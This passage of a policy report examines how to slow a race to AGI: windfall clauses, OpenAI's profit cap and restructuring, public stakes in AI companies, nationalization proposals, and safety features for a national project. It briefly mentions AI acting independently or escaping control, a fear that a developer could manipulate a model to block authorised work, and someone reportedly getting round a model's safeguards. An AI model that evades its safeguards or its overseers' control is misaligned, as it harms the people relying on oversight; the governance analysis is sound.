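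If every firm pledges a share τ of the prize, the firms take risks as if their enmity had fallen from e to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

The reason is that winners and losers value the donated part equally, so a larger donation leaves less to fight over. Suppose there are two firms, each knowing the other's capability, with e at 0.5, d at 0.3 and the maximum capability μ at 2. The paper's formulas then give these results, on a scale where a safe victory without a pledge is worth 1:

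| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 21.4% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 14.0% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 |

Both firms do best by promising to give away everything, because the safety they gain is worth more to them than the profit they lose. They would refuse a full pledge only if d were above about 0.42. With five firms, that limit rises to about 0.67, because the race without a clause is more dangerous and they gain more by making it safer. The firms would then accept a clause even if they disliked the chosen causes more than a rival winning.

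These results are encouraging, but they are for a very strong clause. A pledge of 10 percent, roughly what the company in the $5 trillion example would pay, hardly reduces the danger.

The clause in this model also takes effect only if every competitor signs. This means no firm has to give up profit alone, but any one firm can block the clause by refusing to sign.

Bova and his co-authors found that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause during the race, even after learning who was ahead. But the winner is most tempted to abandon it afterwards, when it has already benefited from a safer race and still has to pay. Bova and his co-authors assume in their model that it does pay. O'Keefe and his co-authors were less sure, since a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world and might be able to bribe officials or outlast its opponents in court.

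Gan tested a smaller prize in the model of three racing labs described earlier. In the main scenario, the prize for winning is half of everything the labs stand to gain. When Gan cut it to a quarter and changed nothing else, the labs reduced capability research from 50 to about 8 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to about 49 percent. That result is slightly better than removing one of the three labs, but much worse than a common speed rule.

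Cutting the prize's share from a half to a quarter requires cutting the prize itself by two-thirds, if each lab's value without the prize stays the same. But even the highest rate in the illustrative windfall function is only 50 percent. The rates also have to rise with profit. If every lab gave away the same fraction of everything it earned, the prize would shrink by the same proportion as the rest of the lab's value, and in Gan's formula the labs would race exactly as hard as before.

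### Who would control the money?

Gan assumes that labs care only about the money they keep. Larks thinks the people who run AI companies would also care a great deal about the money they give away, and that this could make the race worse.

A chief executive normally controls only a small part of a company's profits. The board oversees large spending, and most of the gains go to shareholders, including millions of people with pensions and index funds. Managers would control far more if they chose where a windfall went. Suppose the founder of the company in the $5 trillion example owns a tenth of it. Ignoring tax, the founder's share of the profit would be $500 billion without the clause. With the clause, it would be about $451 billion, but the founder would also direct $488 billion of donations. The founder couldn't spend the donations on personal luxuries but could use them to fund political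 causes. Rival founders often disagree about politics, so they might try even harder to stop one another from winning.

A reader replied that the distributors described in the 2020 report would all be independent of the company, so it was wrong to say that the chief executive would control the money. Larks answered that the criticism concerned how companies were likely to carry out the idea. Larks knew of no firm that had set up a legally binding trust for the purpose, and expected managers to have a lot of say in the design of any such trust.

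The 2020 report gives some support to each side. Its safeguards include recruiting a fund's managers from different countries and giving outsiders a contractual right to sue them. But it also suggests winning over companies by letting them influence how the money is spent.

The disagreement matters because Bova and his co-authors assume that all the firms feel the same way about the donations, whoever wins. If instead the winner values its donations as much as profit, and the losers dislike them as much as they would dislike the winner keeping the money, the clause has no effect in the model and the firms race as before. If the losers dislike the donations even more than that, as Larks fears, the clause makes the race more dangerous. Larks proposed that all the companies agree on the same beneficiaries in advance, which would bring practice closer to the model's assumption.

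### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 report. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published it, said the authors would discuss the idea with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI. OpenAI already had a similar arrangement, which the report described as a possible variant of the clause.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect.

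The cap was stricter than the rules for an ordinary company but looser than those for a nonprofit, which can't pay investors any profit. OpenAI loosened its rules in this way to raise more money, and did not present the cap as a way to slow a race. Instead, it promised in its announcement to merge with another organisation that shared its values if this would avoid a competitive rush, even if its investors then received nothing.

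The cap also varied. OpenAI negotiated it with each investor and expected later ones to accept a cap below 100 times their investment. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", apparently for new investors. In 2023, news outlets reported that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, although OpenAI had not confirmed this. At that rate, a cap of 5 times an investment would exceed 30 times within ten years.

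In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have lost control. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control, but said it would abolish the profit caps. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of many AGI companies. He also said that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that he said easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies.

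Opposition to the restructuring included lawsuits by Elon Musk, court briefs from former employees, and petitions from labour and civil rights groups (Ojha, *OpenAI's Evolving Structure*). The consumer group Public Citizen thought that even the May plan changed too little. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, told Axios that the existing arrangement had already failed, because since November 2023 OpenAI had rushed out risky technology more than its ordinary for-profit rivals had (*Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*, 2025). This is a campaigner's judgement, but the profit cap was in force for the whole period he described.

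The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), published by a campaign that had opposed the original plan, describes the main ones:

- The company's directors must consider only its charitable mission when they decide questions of safety and security.
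- A committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, though a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also dismiss them.
- The company must adopt OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

The campaign called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but noted that almost the same people sat on both boards. It also said the promise to stop competing would not legally bind the company unless OpenAI added it to the certificate of incorporation. None of the concessions restored the profit cap.

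The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued the nonprofit's 26 percent stake in the company at about $130 billion. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Before the change, it had reportedly held about 2 percent plus the right to all profits above the caps. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which arrangement is worth more, because OpenAI has not published the caps in full or said how many extra shares the nonprofit could receive.

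The extra shares resemble another variant in the 2020 report, in which a company gives stock to a nonprofit once the company's profits or market value pass a certain level. OpenAI therefore kept a way of sharing its wealth but dropped the limit on what its investors could gain from winning. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the extra shares may even encourage speed, because the nonprofit that can halt a dangerous release now has a financial reason to want rapid growth.

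If Altman's explanation is accurate, OpenAI gave up its cap because it had more competitors. Bova and his co-authors predicted that more competitors would make firms more eager to join a windfall clause, but their clause bound every firm or none. OpenAI had capped its returns alone and was competing for capital with companies that offered investors unlimited gains. O'Keefe and his co-authors had warned that investors might prefer companies that hadn't signed such a clause. OpenAI could also change its own terms, and had said in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". A company's limit on itself is likely to come under most pressure when the race is most intense, which is also when it would be most useful.

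OpenAI's case is much weaker evidence about a cap that applied to every developer, because investors could not avoid such a cap by backing a rival. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI would have moved faster between 2019 and 2025 without its cap. A limit of 100 times an investment was probably too high to discourage the first investors, and the cap never limited what the organisation as a whole could earn, because every dollar above it would have gone to OpenAI's own nonprofit.

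## Would public or wider ownership of AI companies change how they behave?

A profit cap limits what investors can earn, but it leaves the same people in charge. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump both suggested that the American public should own part of the leading AI companies.

A share in a company usually gives its owner a claim on the profits and a vote on how managers run the business, but an owner can have one without the other. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, owns only about a quarter of the company but appoints all its directors. A public stake could therefore make citizens richer without giving them any say over whether a company releases a dangerous model.

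### Half of every large AI company

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced his plan in a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He argued that the public should share the wealth because AI companies had built their models from the books, songs, computer code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He also wanted the government to be able to block harmful decisions, and mentioned the fear that AI smarter than humans might act independently.

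The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the Senate on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, published by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would create 100 more and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half of the company. Existing owners would keep their shares, which would make up the other half. The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so a founder whose shares carry extra votes could not use them to keep control.

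The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would therefore reach chip makers as well as frontier developers. A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business within 90 days, so Google could no longer own Google DeepMind.

A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast the public's votes and place as many directors on each board as those votes allow. The President would choose its seven members from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate, with no more than four from one party, and the Senate would confirm them. The public's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these aims ahead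 of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. A director who wanted three more months of testing would have much stronger legal protection than one at an ordinary company.

If the public's directors held half the votes on a board, they could block proposals but would need at least one private director's support to pass them. On their own, they could refuse to approve a merger or a new data centre, but they could not order managers to halt a training run already under way. Their influence would depend heavily on which decisions managers have to bring to the board.

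Senator Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth about $7 trillion at current prices. The sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund, would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. That is about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American.

The fund could own shares worth trillions of dollars and have very little cash to distribute. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expected the money to come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many of them don't make a profit.

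His office also said that the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in their value, which is only partly true. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would take half of the loss, which would reduce the payments to citizens.

### Smaller stakes by agreement

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in an April 2026 policy paper, and Altman had raised the idea with Trump in early 2025. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI might give the government a 5 percent stake and hoped other AI developers would do the same. The talks were at a very early stage.

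Sanders's estimate implies that the companies his bill covers are worth about $14 trillion in total. If all of them donated 5 percent, the fund would hold $700 billion, and paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $100. The reported offer is about sharing money, and even if the donated shares carried ordinary votes, a 5 percent holder could not block anything the other owners wanted.

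Trump was vaguer. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies. He also gave a political reason, saying that if people benefited from AI's success, "they're going to like it better" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

The idea fitted what the Trump administration was already doing. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the libertarian Cato Institute that the government held stakes in roughly 20 private companies. One was the chip maker Intel, from which officials had demanded a 10 percent stake when they changed the terms of an earlier grant.

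Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do with any AI shares. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, government-backed investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Most of the industry apart from OpenAI disliked the whole idea, and executives at Microsoft and Meta responded coldly.

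None of the three proposals had made much progress by the end of the year. BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation, lists one sponsor for Sanders's bill and no action after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. On 1 November, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) still described the stakes as something Trump was considering.

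| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's offer | Trump's "partnership" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | 50% of each large AI company | About 5% | Not stated |
| Compulsory? | Yes, through a tax paid in shares | No, a donation | Officials have discussed voluntary transfers |
| Votes | Half of all votes, with board seats to match | No special rights reported | Not stated |
| Use of proceeds | Payments to citizens, health care, education, housing | Returns to citizens | Payments to the public, perhaps through Trump Accounts or a wealth fund |
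| Status by December 2026 | In committee since 18 June | Early talks reported in July | Under discussion at the start of November |

### What an owner of every company would want

A policy that takes part of shareholders' income, such as a windfall clause, does little to slow a race because a company's private owners still earn more by releasing early than by waiting.

In the earlier example of firms A and B, a fund that owned half of both would see the choice differently:

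| | Combined profit of A and B | The fund's half |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 20 | 10 |
| One releases early | 19 | 9.5 |
| Both release early | 16 | 8 |

The fund does best when both firms wait, because it gains nothing when A takes customers from B. Common ownership could therefore reduce rivalry, but the fund would need enough votes to act on its preference, and only Sanders's plan would provide them.

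Yet his bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete, or that "has the effect of coordinating" it. The commission therefore could not use its votes in the most direct way, by telling A and B to wait together. It could press each company separately for better testing, but if both then delayed their models by three months, a court might have to decide whether the commission had broken the rule.

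The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban, because the public's directors would have the same goals at every company. It points to the Clayton Act, an antitrust law that generally bars one person from being a director of two competing firms. It fears that weaker competition would bring fewer new products and slower innovation. Someone who fears a race to AGI would welcome slower innovation at the frontier, but not necessarily in ordinary products, and the bill doesn't distinguish between the two.

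The tax could also slow companies down by making it more expensive to raise money. Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of new shares to buy chips. Private investors would put up all the money but get only half the gains, so the chips would have to be worth more than $20 billion before the private owners as a group came out ahead. Borrowed money and retained profits would not trigger the tax, so it would hold back a loss-making developer more than a profitable one and might reduce the number of competitors.

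Foreign developers could escape both the tax and the public directors. Policy analysts quoted by The Center Square, a news service, predicted that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive some of them abroad. Sanders tried to prevent this with a rule that would still count a company as American if it moved its legal home abroad but kept its management or most of its owners, though the rule would not affect Chinese competitors.

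### When the regulator owns shares

Many critics worry that a government with a stake in AI companies would go easy on them. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says the government, which already buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, cannot regulate them neutrally if it partly owns them. Axios raised the same problem about OpenAI's offer, because officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the decision.

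This conflict grows with the size of the stake. If a new safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10 percent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and its annual payment would fall by about $100 a person. A fund with 5 percent of the same companies would lose $70 billion, and its annual payment would fall by about $10 a person. The plan that gives the public the most control therefore gives the government the most to lose from strict rules. The conflict isn't entirely new, because the federal government already collects 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. But voters would notice a smaller cheque more readily than a dip in tax revenue.

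The government's incentives also depend on whether it owns part of one company or part of every company. If only OpenAI donated shares, the government would gain whenever OpenAI beat its rivals. A government with equal stakes in every developer would have no favourite. It would profit from a rule that made A and B both wait, because their combined profit would rise from 16 to 20. However, it would lose money from a rule that reduced the whole industry's profits, even if that rule prevented a great deal of harm to everyone else.

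A related fear is that the government would rescue AI companies that ran out of money. In November 2025, remarks by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, led to questions about a federal bailout. *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported that officials said they had no plans for one. A public stake would make a bailout harder to refuse, since the public's shares could become worthless if a company failed. Sanders's bill would bar the fund's money from going to a failing AI company, but it would not stop Congress from using other money.

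A company that donates shares receives no money in return, so it goes too far to call the donation "a bailout dressed up in the language of populism", as Quartz noted some people already do. But the company might receive other favours. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. This is a guess about their motives. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, donating 5 percent would cost its owners $50 billion, which is a lot to pay for goodwill but could be worth paying to prevent a strict law.

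Other critics on the right worry that the government would interfere too much. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that a government with direct control of AI could use it to spy on Americans, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes public stakes of any size in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. It expects a government that shares in profits to end up directing the companies, and eventually whole industries.

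Both fears could come true at once. A government might tolerate a risky model because it wanted the income, and use its votes to influence the same model's answers about politics. Sanders's bill would provide some protection by allowing the President to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and by requiring the commission to publish its votes every quarter. But the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader would draw up all the lists of candidates, so a party that controlled both chambers would have a great deal of influence over who sat on the commission.

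DeHaven also rejects Sanders's comparison with Norway and Alaska, which built their funds from oil revenue. Those governments already owned or controlled the oil, he says, whereas Sanders would take shares from private investors. Sanders replies that the raw material of AI, humanity's accumulated knowledge, also belongs to the public. This dispute is about who deserves the money, so settling it would not show that public ownership makes AI safer.

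The most direct defence came from the left. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, published in *The Nation*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that the debate is really about whether the public gets any say as a few companies remake work and public discussion. They criticise Trump for buying into companies with almost no public debate, but do not object to public ownership itself, and they point out that governments in Europe and Asia often own parts of large companies. But the left was divided. The economist Robert Reich compared Trump's stakes to Nazism, and Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, told Semafor that she was sceptical of the AI proposal.

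Wilkins and Tucker give Volkswagen as one example of a company with a public owner. The German state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of its votes while the company was cheating on emissions tests, which it admitted in 2015. The scandal shows that a public owner with seats on the board may not discover or stop what engineers are doing, though one case doesn't prove that public shareholders are useless.

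### Selling shares to the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the 2013 racing model, would spread ownership much more widely without making the state a large shareholder. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government, most likely the United States, would set safety rules. Companies would strengthen their internal governance, and investors would be better protected against a state seizing their property. Countries could add international agreements where useful and possible.

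Bostrom describes this as "basically the status quo", or more exactly as something the status quo partly resembles. He proposed it without great confidence. He wanted a detailed version that people could compare with more ambitious plans, such as a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project or a shared international laboratory like CERN.

He thinks his model has three advantages over such plans, especially if AGI is coming soon. It is more inclusive, because foreigners can buy a share of the gains, which a national project would probably keep for one country. It fits the incentives that companies and investors already have. It is also practical, because it relies on familiar laws. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, explains that courts and investors have tested property rights for a very long time, while a governance system invented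 for AGI would be untested.

Bostrom's plan conflicts with Sanders's. Sanders's tax would take half of every investor's stake, including those of foreigners, and Bostrom wants to protect investors from that kind of seizure. For safety, Sanders relies on public directors inside each company, while Bostrom relies mainly on government rules and better corporate governance.

Wider shareholding might also weaken the race, because people who own part of a rival lose less when it wins. But small holdings may not be enough. Suppose the owners of A and B each hold 20 percent of the other company. If A releases early while B waits, A's owners get 80 percent of A's 15 and 20 percent of B's 4, or 12.8 in total. That is less than the 15 they would get without shared ownership, but more than the 10 they would get if both companies waited. They would prefer to wait only if each group owned more than about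 45 percent of the other company, which is close to a full merger.

The 2013 model is more encouraging, because its teams can cut corners by any amount instead of choosing between two options. In the earlier example of two teams with a 50 percent chance of disaster, foreign shareholdings that reduced enmity by a fifth would lower that chance to 37.5 percent. Nobody knows whether shareholdings would have that effect on governments, which may care more about military power than dividends.

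Some of Bostrom's plan may happen without new policy. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares on the stock market, where far more people could buy them. Unlike the public funds that Sanders and OpenAI proposed, these sales would give nothing to people without savings. Selling shares to millions of small investors may also do little to restrain the people who run a company, because scattered shareholders rarely act together.

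## Should a government bring frontier development into one national project?

Bostrom wanted people to compare his plan with more ambitious ones, such as a national AGI programme, in which the government would bring the country's frontier developers together under its control. Firms A and B would answer to the same managers, so neither could gain by releasing a model while the other was still testing. The government might take ownership of the companies (*nationalization*), but some supporters think contracts and emergency powers would be enough.

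### The safety case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge into it more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane option, and much of his reasoning is about safety.

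Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in the world at first, and he doesn't want a chief executive or a nonprofit's board to command it. He argues that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. He writes that the special arrangements at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman.

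A government could also protect the project better against theft. The most valuable part of a trained model is its *weights*, the numbers it has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably couldn't keep its weights from Chinese spies who made stealing them their top priority. His project would vet its researchers strictly, monitor them constantly and have them work in secure government facilities. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up such a programme, describes all the American frontier labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has access to them. This sweeping claim is hard for outsiders to check. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a more cautious finding by the research organisation RAND, that companies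 may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. Companies could get that help without merging, because the same agencies could guard three companies' data centres, though it would cost more.

The argument for merging companies is stronger when it comes to speed. Suppose three American companies are all a year ahead of anyone abroad. They have plenty of time for testing, but none can use it, because a company that stops for three months may fall behind the other two. A single project could stop without falling behind a domestic rival. Aschenbrenner calls this choosing to "spend some of our lead". He doubts that regulation could do the same, because he expects the situation to change every week once AI starts to improve itself. He also admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

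### Safety or beating China

People also support a national project because they want the United States to reach AGI before China. This goal is separate from safety, and a project designed for one may serve the other badly.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, opened the recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) with a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before others. The recommendation contains nothing about testing models or stopping if they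 prove dangerous. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners that February, noted that neither the Trump administration nor Congress planned to regulate AI much. Nearly two years later, private companies still build the leading American models.

Aschenbrenner makes both arguments. He wants a lead that the project can spend on safety, and he wants the project to build its computing cluster at record speed and beat "the authoritarian powers". The two aims are compatible only while the lead is large. With a lead of 12 months, the project could delay twice for three months each time and still be six months ahead. If China responded with its own project and cut the lead to two months, a single three-month delay would put the United States behind. Aschenbrenner imagines almost exactly this situation, in which safety tests give unclear results and news arrives of a Chinese theft, but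 he doesn't say what the project should do. Merging the American companies would still leave a race between two countries, and in Tan's model two players are enough to produce reckless deployment.

Charles Jennings, the former head of an AI company that worked with the California Institute of Technology, had combined the two arguments a year earlier. His 2023 Politico essay *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, republished by the website Portside, describes a face-recognition system called NeuralEye. When a colleague showed it a photograph of his young son, it ranked the boy's father as the third-closest match among 14,000 stored faces, although nobody had taught it about families. The engineer who wrote its algorithm couldn't explain how. Jennings concluded that Congress could never write rules fast enough for systems whose behavior surprised even their makers. He wanted the next president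 to announce, within 100 days of taking office, an emergency plan for the government to take control of the most advanced models and put them under a "Humane AI Commission" of experts.

Trump did not do this when he took office in January 2025. The proposal also has a gap, because a federal commission would understand NeuralEye no better than the engineer did. Under public ownership, the commission could be more willing than a private company to wait until it understood more. Yet Jennings opposed a pause because China would benefit, and wrote that the one thing worse than runaway AI might be a worldwide AI system run by Xi Jinping. A commission that shared this view would have good reason to accept a large risk of losing control to stay ahead of China.

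### Turning failed companies into national laboratories

The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders want to nationalize AI companies to escape the race to AGI. Their essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in the Guardian and on Schneier's blog in August 2026, proposes that the government wait for the two companies to fail before taking them over. They think the companies could fail because new models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and compete with free models that are nearly as good.

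The government would then split each company in two. Research would go to public bodies like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress. The data centres would be run like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no special payout, and researchers' pay would fall to civil-service levels. The laboratories would try to make AI useful to the public rather than build AGI, and would limit the computing power used for training according to its costs and benefits.

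Many readers of Schneier's blog disliked the plan. Some called it a bailout and said private buyers would buy anything worth having. Others didn't trust the current government, or any government, to run AI for the public good. Schneier and Sanders had partly anticipated the bailout complaint by ruling out payouts, but taxpayers would still have to cover the running costs of laboratories that had failed to make a profit.

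The plan might also fail to slow a race. Google can fund Google DeepMind from its other businesses, so it could survive a crash that ruined OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers who didn't want a civil servant's salary could move there, and Schneier and Sanders say that dissatisfied researchers are free to leave. The government might end up owning two of the more cautious developers while the rest kept racing. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still in business, so the plan's condition had not been met.

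### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, expected the government to get most of what it wanted without a single national project. They define soft nationalization as the government increasing its control over AI labs one policy at a time as national security concerns grow. They list 13 kinds of measures, including inspections, limits on training, restrictions on customers, security checks for staff, control over the publication of research, and government shareholdings.

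They thought full nationalization unlikely for practical reasons. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built their long-term plans around AI. Taking over their laboratories would provoke lawsuits and a collapse in the companies' share prices. One reader objected that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around these problems. The reply was that ownership might add little if the government already controlled the uses it cared about.

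*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in The Cairo Review, describes government control of AI labs as growing in stages. The government first finds out what companies are building, then gains a say over model releases, then brings the labs into its own secret work. The analysis treats outright nationalization as a last resort, most likely after a crisis. The table shows how far the United States had gone with each kind of control.

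| Kind of control | What the government gains | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Knowledge of what companies are training | A 2023 order covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Purchasing | Influence over how it may use a model | The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic |
| Release | A say over who can use a model | Officials temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 |
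| Compulsory contracts | First claim on companies' work and computing power | The Defense Production Act might allow this |
| Ownership | The right to appoint managers | No frontier developer so far |

The Fable 5 case shows how improvised this control can be, since nobody had settled in advance who should decide on restrictions. Officials thought someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, reportedly after a warning from Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions.

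Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence. It also lets the president control the supply of essential materials and facilities. A president might use these powers to reserve so much computing power for one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their owners but could no longer compete. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

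Cheng and Katzke also predicted that the government would not slow frontier development unless China and other rivals agreed to do the same, which would weaken the safety case for a national project. If they are right, a government that gained control over every American lab would probably use it to keep models away from China and get them to the army, rather than use its lead to slow down.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

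The clearest test of government control so far began as a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In early 2026 the department was already using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in classified systems. Anthropic refused to authorise two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Officials thought a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful military uses. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would bar its products from military work.

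Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, a judge suspended one designation in March, and the agency that buys technology for civilian departments then restored Anthropic's products (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). In August the same court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after the designation, which would be odd if it believed the company was a saboteur.

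The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law, ruling two to one for the government on 25 September (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work, so the Pentagon could go on removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

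The dispute was about who decides what a model may do, not how fast Anthropic trained new models or how well it tested them, so it doesn't show that a national project would neglect testing. It does count against Aschenbrenner's confidence in the government's chain of command, because in this case the company wanted tighter limits on a dangerous technology than the government did. Anthropic could refuse and go to court because it was a separate company. The managers of a national project would have found it much harder to refuse their own employer.

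The government's action also pushed a frontier developer out of military work, which is the opposite of bringing developers together. If the label deters other customers, it could change the balance between competitors without making any of them more careful.

### Seven safety features

Suppose the government set up a project anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse asked how it could avoid making things worse. She held semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which an interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on the answers, and looked for precedents in nuclear power, intelligence and industry. She takes no position on whether a project is likely or desirable. She proposes seven features:

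| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can stop a training run. A longer pause needs approval from more senior people |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts, with powers granted by Congress, decide whether to train or use each new model |
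| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the project's safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage |
| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks foreign progress and plans for crises, including a stolen model and a coup by people inside the project |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI |
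| Automated research plan | The board limits how much AI systems may speed up the project's own research |

Several of these proposals borrow from working systems. The pause rule resembles the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it. The emergency reports would be modeled on a channel that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which cut the time for urgent news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. The geopolitics office would be separate from the builders because builders might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. Some Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken fears about German and Soviet progress had made them less careful.

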